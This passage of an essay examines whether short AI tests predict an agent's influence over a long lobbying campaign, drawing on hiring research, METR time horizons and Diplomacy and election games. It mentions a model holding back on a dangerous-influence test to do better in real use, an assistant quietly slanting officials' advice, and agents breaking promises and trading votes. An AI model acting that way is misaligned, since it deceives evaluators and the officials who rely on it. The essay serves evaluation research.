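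All of them talked to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers changed its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. There were five settings, including the unmodified model. At one extreme the model was cold and formal. At the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user as a friend would. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

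The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the relationship-avoiding ones. On scales from 0 to 100, people were 6.0 points sadder that the week's conversations were over and felt 10.3 points better understood. They also scored 2.7 points higher on a measure of reliance that included acting on the AI's advice. But they didn't find relationship-seeking AI any more helpful. The moderately friendly setting usually worked best, and people liked the most extreme version less.

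A single session would have given a misleading picture of these effects, as the table shows.

| Effect of relationship-seeking | First or only session | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the AI | 11 points higher | 4 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | No clear effect a month later | 5.8 points higher |
| Choosing to say goodbye to the AI at the end | No clear effect | Most common at the moderate setting |

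A short test would have overestimated how long the friendly versions stayed more engaging, and it would have missed the later wish for more. The friendly versions were still more engaging in the twentieth session, so the direction of the first effect held. After a month, 44% of people said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after one session. The researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

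The results only partly fit the stock model. Sadness at the end of the week grew by an average of 1.9 points a week, though mainly in the last week, when people knew that the conversations were about to stop. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. Daily contact therefore strengthened one part of the relationship while weakening another. Human relationships may lose novelty in the same way, but an official who feels less and less understood by a lobbyist is unlikely to do more for him.

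People noticed when the AI remembered them but, surprisingly, memory had no clear effect on most outcomes. The friendlier versions seemed to people to remember more, even without memory. These results are mildly reassuring for evaluators whose tests have no memory between episodes, if they only want to measure rapport. Seeming to remember wouldn't help the insurers' agent for long, because the landlords will expect it to remember its promises.

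Gausen's definition of influence includes making people feel something they otherwise wouldn't, so this attachment counts. But influence over an institution also requires changing a decision. The trial's closest measure of that is reliance, and the effect on reliance was small. Like the persuasion researchers, Kirk and colleagues paid people for their time, so their trial can't show whether a busy official would talk to an AI a second time. A deputy commissioner might find it strange for a lobbyist's chatbot to share its feelings about vacant homes.

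### Standing and built-in access

An AI agent has never worked for a senator and has no personal ties to officials, who use relationships to decide whom to trust. Bertrand and colleagues quote John Boehner, a Republican leader in the House, who argued in 2006 that many lobbyists were complete mysteries to members, and that without long-standing personal relationships members couldn't tell the honest ones from the rest. An AI agent also has no career to lose. A human lobbyist who lies to the department may never work in that state again, while the insurers can replace an agent the same day it lies.

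The client still has something to lose, so officials may judge the agent by the association that sent it, which would favour the old association. But an association keeps the agent's records when it changes models, while a human lobbyist who leaves takes his friendships with him. An agent can also keep in touch with every legislator in the state for almost nothing, which would raise k in the stock model. That advantage would shrink if every other interest group did the same, because legislators would have no more time to read the messages.

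The argument about standing looks much weaker for assistants that people already use. Campaign chatbots rarely got replies, but Kingsland's city manager went to ChatGPT himself, so it didn't need an introduction or donors to reach him. Many people also use such systems for more than work. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of them had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

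A widely used assistant could hold a position a little like the Medici's. The deputy commissioner, the landlords' lawyer and a legislator on the review committee might all consult the same one about the vacancy rule without talking to each other. It wouldn't ordinarily carry information between their conversations, and none of them would have asked it to pursue the insurers' goal. But if it had a slight bias toward shorter thresholds, that bias could enter the draft, the objection and the committee's questions, even if no single conversation was very persuasive.

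The insurers can't simply buy this access. Their agent writes to the department from outside, while the assistant answers from inside it. Both could be the same model with the same scores on every component test, so an evaluator who knows only those scores might overrate the agent's influence and underrate the assistant's. Whoever trains the assistant is much better placed to use its access than any lobbying client.

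Officials who consult an assistant still make the decisions. They choose what to ask, and most of their questions will leave little room to push a policy. A lobbyist can spend a whole meeting on the vacancy rule, while the assistant might get one question about it between a spreadsheet and a speech. An official can also check the assistant's answer with a colleague or a rival system. And an assistant could lose much of its influence if it were caught deceiving users, even though it has no career at stake. A lobbyist who deceives one department may still be welcome in the next state, but if users found that a popular assistant was slanting its advice on insurance rules, officials everywhere could stop trusting it in the same week.

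## How well short tests have predicted long performance

Nobody has tested AI agents on persuasion, bargaining and legal drafting and then followed them through two-year lobbying campaigns. But employers have compared job applicants' test scores with their later performance for about a century, and AI researchers have begun to compare models' results on short tests with their results on longer ones. Most of these cases differ from lobbying in important ways, but they give some idea of how much a good short test can predict.

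### Hiring

Employers use tests lasting an hour or a day to predict how someone will work for years. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring tests, and their validity estimates became the standard ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, concluded that many such estimates were too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20. The last column of the table converts the revised validity into the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants is the better worker, assuming scores and performance are normally distributed.

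| Test | What the applicant does | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Chance of picking the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers the same questions as everyone else | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | Does a small piece of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | Solves verbal, numerical and reasoning problems | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Assessment centre | Spends a day or so on role plays, meetings and other exercises | 0.37 | 0.29 | 59% |

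Guessing would give 50%. Work samples are the most like component tests. Assessment centres are more like the composite, because they combine several exercises and involve other people. Yet they predict about as well as a written ability test. The studies behind each row cover different jobs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

The revision depends on a statistical correction. A company can follow only the people it hires, as Dawes's university could follow only the students it admitted, and their narrower range of scores lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When a company hires the half of applicants who score highest on the test, the spread of scores shrinks to 60% of its original size, and an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes about 0.40 after correction. But in many studies, researchers test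 existing employees whom the company chose in some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread then rarely falls below 90% of its original size, so 0.25 should become only about 0.28. Earlier summaries had often applied the larger correction to both kinds of study.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the reasons for leaving studies of existing employees uncorrected. Other critics object that the new figure for ability tests doesn't account for job complexity. Even if the old validity of 0.51 is right, ability scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in performance.

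Most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which may be a poor choice for jobs that involve persuasion. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues, 1998) found that general cognitive ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with actual sales. A measure of people's desire to achieve correlated 0.41 with sales. Salespeople with higher cognitive ability apparently impressed their supervisors without selling more. An evaluator who checked influence tests against experts' opinions of which agents were influential could make a similar mistake.

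Researchers disagree about whether tests predict performance less well as the years pass. *Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) found that correlations between tests and performance generally fall over time. But *Joint Relation of Experience and Ability With Job Performance* (Schmidt and colleagues, 1988) found that more able workers kept about the same advantage through their first five years in the job.

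Interpersonal skill may take longer than firmness to affect pay. Jansen and Stoop (2001), in *The Dynamics of Assessment Center Validity*, followed graduates' salaries for seven years after an assessment centre. Ratings of the graduates' firmness predicted salary growth throughout, but ratings of their interpersonal effectiveness predicted it only after several years. An evaluator who checked a test of interpersonal skill against one year of results might therefore discard it too early.

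Perhaps the best evidence for component tests comes from Belgian medical schools. In *The Validity of Interpersonal Skills Assessment Via Situational Judgment Tests*, Lievens and Sackett (2012) followed 723 students who had taken a video test at admission, choosing how to respond to people in short scenes. Their scores correlated at about 0.2 with job performance nine years later, and improved on predictions from cognitive ability tests alone. At that correlation, the higher scorer of two doctors has a 56% chance of being the better performer, which is only a little better than a coin toss but impressive for a multiple-choice test taken nine years earlier.

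### Best effort and ordinary effort

Tests and jobs also differ in how hard people try. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988), in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, asked supermarket cashiers to process a standard trolley of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. They compared the results with the cashiers' normal speed, which the tills had recorded. The correlation was about 0.3 among experienced cashiers and below 0.2 among new ones, although both measures came from the same cashiers doing the same work.

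The timed trolley test measured maximum performance, which is how well people do when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and can keep up the effort because the test is short. Typical performance is how well they do on an ordinary shift, when motivation matters more. The cashier results may be unusually low, since a later meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman found an average correlation of 0.42 between maximum and typical performance.

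The distinction can matter for an AI model too, even though it doesn't get bored, because a test creates unusually good conditions. The model has one clear goal, the relevant facts are in front of it, and no earlier work competes for its attention. Evaluators also help it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software that suits the model and fixes failures unrelated to ability. In month fourteen of the vacancy campaign, the agent would be working from its own old notes for a client who has changed his mind twice, and nobody would tell it which of the day's forty emails mattered.

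A model's results can also vary when it repeats the same task. METR reports that on tasks that took human experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some evaluations count a task as solved if any of several attempts works. Those scores can overstate how well an agent would do when it gets only one attempt, as in its first meeting with the deputy commissioner.

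We can safely assume that a test of maximum performance doesn't greatly understate what people can do. This is less certain with AI models, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous influence might hold back and then perform better in a real campaign.

### Correlations between short and long AI tests

AI researchers report much higher correlations than hiring researchers do. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built small automated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, traits they suspected long tasks require. A simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated 0.95 with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in software projects. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with many evaluations that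 take hundreds.

Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their model predicted SWE-bench scores correctly but with large error bars, and they want to repeat the work with more models. A correlation of 0.95 across ten models, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99. Trying several tests and reporting the one with the highest correlation also overstates how well that test would do in a repeat.

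A similar method has since worked on more benchmarks. *PACE* (2026) selects questions from cheap benchmarks to predict how models will score on four expensive tests of agents. For models left out of the fitting, its average error was under 4%, at less than 1% of the cost of running the full tests. It ranked about 85% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 64% for structured interviews.

Part of the difference comes from the range of candidates. Applicants for one job tend to be fairly similar, while a set of AI models may include some that can barely use a computer and others that can run experiments. Suppose a test correlates 0.95 with performance on long tasks across all models, but an evaluator wants to choose among the newest ones, whose scores vary only a fifth as much. If the errors are the same size for all models, the correlation among the newest ones is 0.52. Hiring researchers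 argue about this same problem, and it makes the high correlations in AI research less useful than they appear for choosing between two leading models.

The name of a test can also mislead, because a test can predict performance even if the skill it's named after doesn't cause that performance. Among primary-school children, height correlates with reading ability because older children are taller and read better. General capability could similarly explain correlations between AI models' scores. Newer models with more training tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two scores rise together. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which compared seven models on 109 coding tasks, the number of times a user had to correct a model had a correlation of −0.92 with its success rate. But training a model only to avoid corrections wouldn't necessarily make it a better programmer. Likewise, a correlation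 of 0.95 between an adaptability test and SWE-bench doesn't show that adaptability helps models fix software.

Evaluators can check this by holding general capability fixed. Let r be the correlation between a persuasion test and influence, a the correlation between the persuasion test and general capability, and b the correlation between influence and general capability. The correlation that remains among equally capable models is

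(r − a·b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a is 0.9, b is 0.8 and r is 0.75, the remaining correlation is 0.11, and the persuasion test adds almost nothing to a general benchmark that costs far less to run. If r is 0.85, the remaining correlation is 0.50 and the test is worth having. These two values of r are hard to tell apart without dozens of models, and errors in measuring general capability would leave some of its effect in the remaining correlation.

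A cleaner test would change one skill and leave the rest of the model the same. The MIT negotiation competition came close by varying only the agents' instructions, but instructions change a model's manner more than its skill. Training a model further in that one skill would be a more direct test.

An evaluator who only wants to rank models can use the correlation between test scores and influence without knowing what causes it, much as a teacher could use height to guess which children read best. But if a developer trains a model specifically for persuasion, that correlation would predict a large gain in influence that might never appear.

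### How success falls as tasks get longer

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. This supports critics of component tests, because an agent could do well in every short episode and still fail in a long campaign.

To measure this, METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of how success declines beyond that point. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, one failure ruins the whole chain, and each minute of human work carries the same risk. The chance of success is then

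2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Success halves with each added h, as the amount of a radioactive material halves with each half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task and a chance of 1 in 1,024 of completing a ten-hour one.

Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he considered close enough given the noise. The fit looks much worse for some newer agents. In February 2026, estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about one fourteenth. The next month, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced the 50% estimate to about 12 hours but left most of the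 discrepancy.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) drops the assumption of a constant failure rate, following an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's curve raises t/h to a power k, and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. He estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, so humans do better on very long tasks than agents with the same 50% horizon, possibly because humans are better at correcting earlier mistakes. METR uses a different curve, shown here for an agent whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

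| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The curves are fairly close for tasks near the horizon, where most of the data are, but their predicted chances of success differ by a factor of about 90 for tasks ten times as long. Suppose the vacancy campaign would take a human lobbyist 600 hours and the agent has a 16-hour horizon. The agent's chance of success is about 1 in 190 billion with a constant failure rate, 1 in 450 with the falling rate and 1 in 40 on METR's curve. None of these is a sensible forecast for lobbying, but they show how much an extrapolation from short tasks depends on the choice of curve.

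The failure rate may appear to fall over time only because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Then 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 7% of the surviving attempts fail in the eleventh, because nearly all of them are on easy tasks. The failure rate on each task stays constant throughout. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't distinguish this from a real decline, and tries to tell the two apart using repeated runs of the same task. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task should tend to succeed or fail together.

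Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises, as one would expect if errors build up. In the newer data, whether the rate appeared to rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All these results rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as how separate runs are related. It therefore remains uncertain whether an agent that has lasted ten months in a campaign is less likely to fail than it was at the start, or more likely because small mistakes have built up.

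### What the time horizons leave out

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a limit Claude Mythos Preview had already reached in May 2026. The exact values of shorter horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the rate of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

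The kind of task matters more for lobbying. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR says most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and nobody has measured one for lobbying.

METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Parts of a campaign are similar. The agent can answer each of two hundred public comments separately, and one poor answer won't ruin the rest. But its deal with the landlords depends on what it has already told the department. Assuming a constant risk of total failure is therefore probably too pessimistic for work like the comments and reasonable for work like the deal.

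METR has started to test models on work that requires more judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but when models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an official is ready to hear about vacant homes is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program.

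OpenAI's own records show a similar difference between kinds of work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the kind of task mattered more than a doubling of its length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can do. OpenAI's tasks, agents and scoring all differ from METR's, so messiness may not explain the whole gap, but its direction is consistent with METR's own warnings.

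### Good answers and unfinished experiments

In biology, high scores on a short test did not carry over to the longer task of helping beginners in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their expertise (Götting et al., 2025).

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

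The AI did seem to help with individual steps. People who had it did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But participants also had to complete a molecular cloning task, in which the models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Overall success looks more like the product of the results at each step, or the result at the weakest step, than their sum, since doing better at most steps did not lead more people to complete the full sequence of tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

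The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Only 4 people with AI and 5 without it finished the core sequence, so the study would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025. Newer models might do much better, and so might users who can recognise a wrong answer.

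The written test also measured the model alone, while the trial measured a novice using a model. A similar loss could occur in lobbying if the agent only advises the association's staff, who might ask it the wrong questions or ignore a good draft. This problem would matter less if the agent wrote to the department directly.

### When other people remember

An agent that breaks a program can restore the old version and try again, and participants in the laboratory trial had unlimited attempts at each task. An official who receives a misleading email may remember who sent it, and the agent can't undo that. But she might also help the agent by pointing out an error in a draft and allowing another week to fix it.

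Hiring is the closest comparison, because colleagues remember an employee's past behaviour and respond to it. The validities of hiring tests, roughly 0.2 to 0.4, are probably a better starting point for institutional influence than the 0.95 from software. But a new employee gets a desk, a manager and colleagues who mostly want the work to succeed, while the insurers' agent has to gain access on its own and faces landlords who want it to fail. Sales work is somewhat closer to lobbying, since customers can refuse to meet the salesperson or buy from a rival, and the validity of ability tests for sales jobs fell almost to zero when researchers measured performance by actual sales.

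Hiring studies also follow the same person from the test to the job, but the insurers might replace the model behind their agent three times in two years while the department still deals with what looks like the same lobbyist. The old model's promises and reputation would carry over to the new one, but its test scores would no longer describe how the agent behaves.

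## Longer tests that try to capture the whole

A test would resemble the vacancy campaign more closely if the agent had to plan, persuade and bargain over many turns, among several parties who remembered what it did. Researchers mostly use games for this. A game can simulate years of dealings in a few hours of computing, and researchers can rerun it as often as their budget allows.

### Diplomacy

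The usual choice is Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds more than half wins. Before each set of moves, the players negotiate, mostly in private, and may promise anything. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Every army and fleet has the same strength, so an attack on a defended territory fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit can belong to another player. Players therefore need allies to expand. But the rules don't enforce promises, and only one player can win outright, so allies have a reason to turn on each other eventually.

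This kind of game covers much that the component tests leave out. A player has to choose whom to approach and when to act, and has to deal again with people it has let down. But it doesn't have to work to gain access to its rivals, because every one of them will receive its messages.

In 2022 Meta's system Cicero became the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. It paired a fairly small language model with separate planning software. Over 40 anonymous online games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than once. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that although Cicero wins most of its games, it has not mastered communication and persuasion. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from better moves. Even a long test that combines several skills can therefore mislead evaluators about which skill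 produced the result.

### Good planners who did worse when they could talk

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning puzzles and on games of Diplomacy played with and without messages. The table shows results from games with four agents. The last column shows how often other players accepted a model's proposals, as judged by another model.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Supply centres without messages | Supply centres with messages | Proposals accepted |
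|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 17 | 10 | 67% |
| o1-preview | Not reported | 15 | 11 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 16 | 16 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 15 | 17 | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6% | 7 | 8 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 0 | 5 | 41% |

The strongest planner, o1, lost seven centres when the players could talk, and GPT-4o overtook it. Other players accepted o1's proposals far more often than GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have overtaken o1 by being the better talker. o1 came fourth, although an evaluator who added a planning score to a persuasion score would have put it first by a wide margin.

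Among the five models with a puzzle score, the correlation between that score and supply centres is 0.73 when nobody can talk and 0.28 when everybody can. Five models are too few to show that either correlation differs from zero, but the drop is what critics of component tests would expect.

Yao and colleagues think that so much social interaction disrupts a model's planning. Another explanation is that o1 was too peaceful, since a player at peace with all its neighbours has nowhere to expand. The model favoured peace over conflict by about nine to one, while DeepSeek-R1 was roughly balanced and did no worse when messages were allowed.

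Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, suspected something similar of OpenAI's o3, which kept friendly relations even when it had a large army. They compared it with Kimi-K2, a more aggressive model. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, but with messages it led by only 0.65, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Based on their reported p-values, the difference between the two leads could easily be due to chance.

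Their main contribution is open software that lets almost any language model play the full game without special training. In their benchmark, each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. The score adds up the years a model survived, the supply centres it held and a bonus for winning early. Across 12 models, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with LMArena ratings, which are based on single answers. So a very short test predicted performance in a long game, although the small sample leaves a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.12 to 0.89. General capability could explain the correlation, as it could for the software tests.

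Instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. With its original prompt, Devstral-Small won 3 games out of 10 as France. When the researchers told it to attack and warned that holding its position meant losing, it won 9. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, by the project's makers, reports a similar change in GPT-5, a much stronger model, which went from an easy opponent to a serious contender when prompted to be aggressive. A Diplomacy score therefore measures a model together with its prompt, and a client who writes a better prompt than the evaluator could get a much more capable agent.

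### Talk, promises and winning

Games between people give a better idea of whether talking well goes with winning. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a model label messages from human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. They also counted how many supply centres each player gained that game year. All eight tactics correlated with gains, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers who held the same number of centres at the time.

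These correlations are at the low end of those for hiring tests, and they may overstate the tactics' effect. The number of sentences a player wrote correlated at least 0.83 with each tactic. Li and colleagues adjusted for length, but the effects of two such closely correlated variables are hard to separate. A player who is doing well may also have more allies to write to.

They also used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres, with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A logistic regression, which adds up its inputs on a logarithmic scale, did about as well as two methods that can find interactions between inputs automatically. Some of the inputs may already have been products of two tactics, so this only weakly supports adding scores.

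Keeping promises seems to matter less for winning than one might hope. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify four models' promises and check them against the models' next orders. Kimi-K2, which had the benchmark's second-highest score, broke 51% of its promises, while Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35%. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack. Some of these broken promises were probably due to incompetence, since the game software rejected 6–14% of models' orders as invalid.

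The benchmark also stopped in the game year 1925, and no player met the same rivals in another game. The insurers' agent will meet the landlords again after the rule changes, so a habit that does little harm in Diplomacy could ruin it. But success may do a player more harm in Diplomacy than in lobbying. Most models increasingly classed the other players as enemies as they gained territory, whereas a lobbyist who wins one rule change may get a better hearing on the next.

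*Age of LLM* (2026) tests more recent models in a two-player war game in which neither side can see the whole map. Fifteen models played 54 matches. They sent each other many diplomatic offers but almost never trusted them, and accepted peace only once. GPT-5.5 ranked first, undefeated in seven matches, but a model that normally loses one match in four would also go seven without a loss about 13% of the time. Most matches ended with one side rushing to build a nuclear weapon, which *Age of LLM* attributes largely to rules that let a player launch in secret. The models' distrust may therefore reflect this game more than how they would treat a landlords' association.

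### Workers, managers and elections

Diplomacy has no offices to win, but *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Hierarchical Game, which adds offices to a standard economics experiment. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token contributed returns 0.32 to the agent who gave it and 1.28 in total to the other four, so the group earns the most when everyone contributes, even though each agent would earn more by keeping its own tokens.

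One agent may serve as manager. The manager sees what each agent contributed and can spend tokens to punish or reward them. Each token spent takes three tokens from an agent or gives it three. In some versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private offers, and the winner may draw a salary. Each game lasts 20 rounds.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour as an ordinary player does not directly predict how well it manages. The table shows how often each model contributed anything when there was no manager and there were no messages, and how much each agent gained when that model was the permanent manager.

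| Model | Contributed as a player | Tokens gained per agent under its management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 340 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 323 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 310 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 330 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 227 |

Grok hardly ever contributed but was the second-best manager, while GPT-4o almost always contributed and came fifth. The other four models have the same rank in both columns. The overall rank correlation is 0.49, about as high as for the best hiring tests, but six models are too few to tell a modest relationship with two exceptions from no relationship.

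The workers in these groups were copies of the same model as the manager, so a high score might reflect good workers rather than good management. Seyedin and colleagues checked this by putting one model in charge of four copies of another. Claude's copies contributed in every round even under Qwen, the worst manager, but they gave an average of only 10 tokens each, compared with 19.9 under Grok. The manager partly determined how much the workers gave, though how often they contributed depended mostly on the workers themselves.

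Paying the manager changed how some models sought votes, an effect that a test without pay would have missed. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered private deals for votes only when the manager's job came with five extra tokens per round. Claude and Qwen made such offers whether or not the job was paid, and GPT-4o made none. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace in full.

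The elections are the most interesting result for institutional influence. In groups of five copies of one model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. The copies had identical skills, so no component score could explain why one held office rather than another. Challengers split the vote, and the incumbent won with the largest share. Groups of different models changed manager in only 4 of 48 elections. An early win mattered more than any difference in skill between these models, at least over 20 rounds.

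The numbers are not very reliable, however. In one experiment without managers or messages, Gemini contributed in 96% of rounds, but in another with the same stated conditions it contributed in 55.5%. DeepSeek contributed in 64% and 97%, respectively. The researchers ran each setup only two to five times and reported no margins of error. The models were also well behind the best available in 2026, and agents carried no reputation over from earlier games and could not leave a bad group.

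### Checking simulations against real politics

A few tests compare simulated politics with what governments did. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, mostly about AI. It scores predictions of whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it affects, and whether it helps or harms each of them. The answers come from official records and, for 679 cases, from people who coded the evidence. All the test cases date from 2024 or later.

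For passage, they report the average of the accuracy on measures that passed and on those that failed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Text of the measure | 0.80 |
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| Text and earlier political events | 0.89 |

The place where someone proposed a measure predicted its success better than its text did, much as the same model bill passes in some states and fails in others. Adding the events that led up to the measure improved predictions most, which supports the view that timing matters. Part of the effect of jurisdiction may come from how the researchers found their cases, since some places supplied mostly successful measures.

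GPS-Bench also tests whether it helps to simulate each interest group separately. A single model that considered everyone at once scored 0.77 out of 1 on predicting who gains and who loses. Separate agents for each group scored 0.65, which rose to 0.70 after they exchanged three rounds of messages. Further training on past cases also helped the separate agents.

Models may also recall outcomes from their training data instead of predicting them. Le and colleagues' main forecasting model had training data only up to September 2021, which reduces this problem but makes the model very old. Failed bills are hard to use because a bill may not count as failed until the legislature's term ends. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough for a fully clean test of newer models, and are holding 68 predictions until the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

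GPS-Bench tests whether a model can forecast politics, but not whether it can influence politics. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) comes closer to testing influence by simulating the coalition negotiations that three parties held after the 2019 election in Flanders. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each party's manifesto and had the copies negotiate 22 policy areas over four rounds. A fourth agent, based on the largest party's model, drafted the agreement.

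Another model then compared each provision with the real agreement. About 10% matched, 36% matched in part and 54% did not appear in it. Of the provisions carried over intact from a manifesto, 53% matched at least in part, compared with 25% of those the agents invented during the talks. Many of the invented provisions were precise budgets, percentages and deadlines.

It's hard to know whether 46% is good, because Van Mulders and colleagues report no simple comparison, such as copying the largest party's manifesto. The real agreement may also have been in the base model's training data. And a provision can match in part while getting the direction wrong. In one case, the simulated parties strengthened an equality body that the real agreement wound down. The researchers say their method should count such contradictions as missing.

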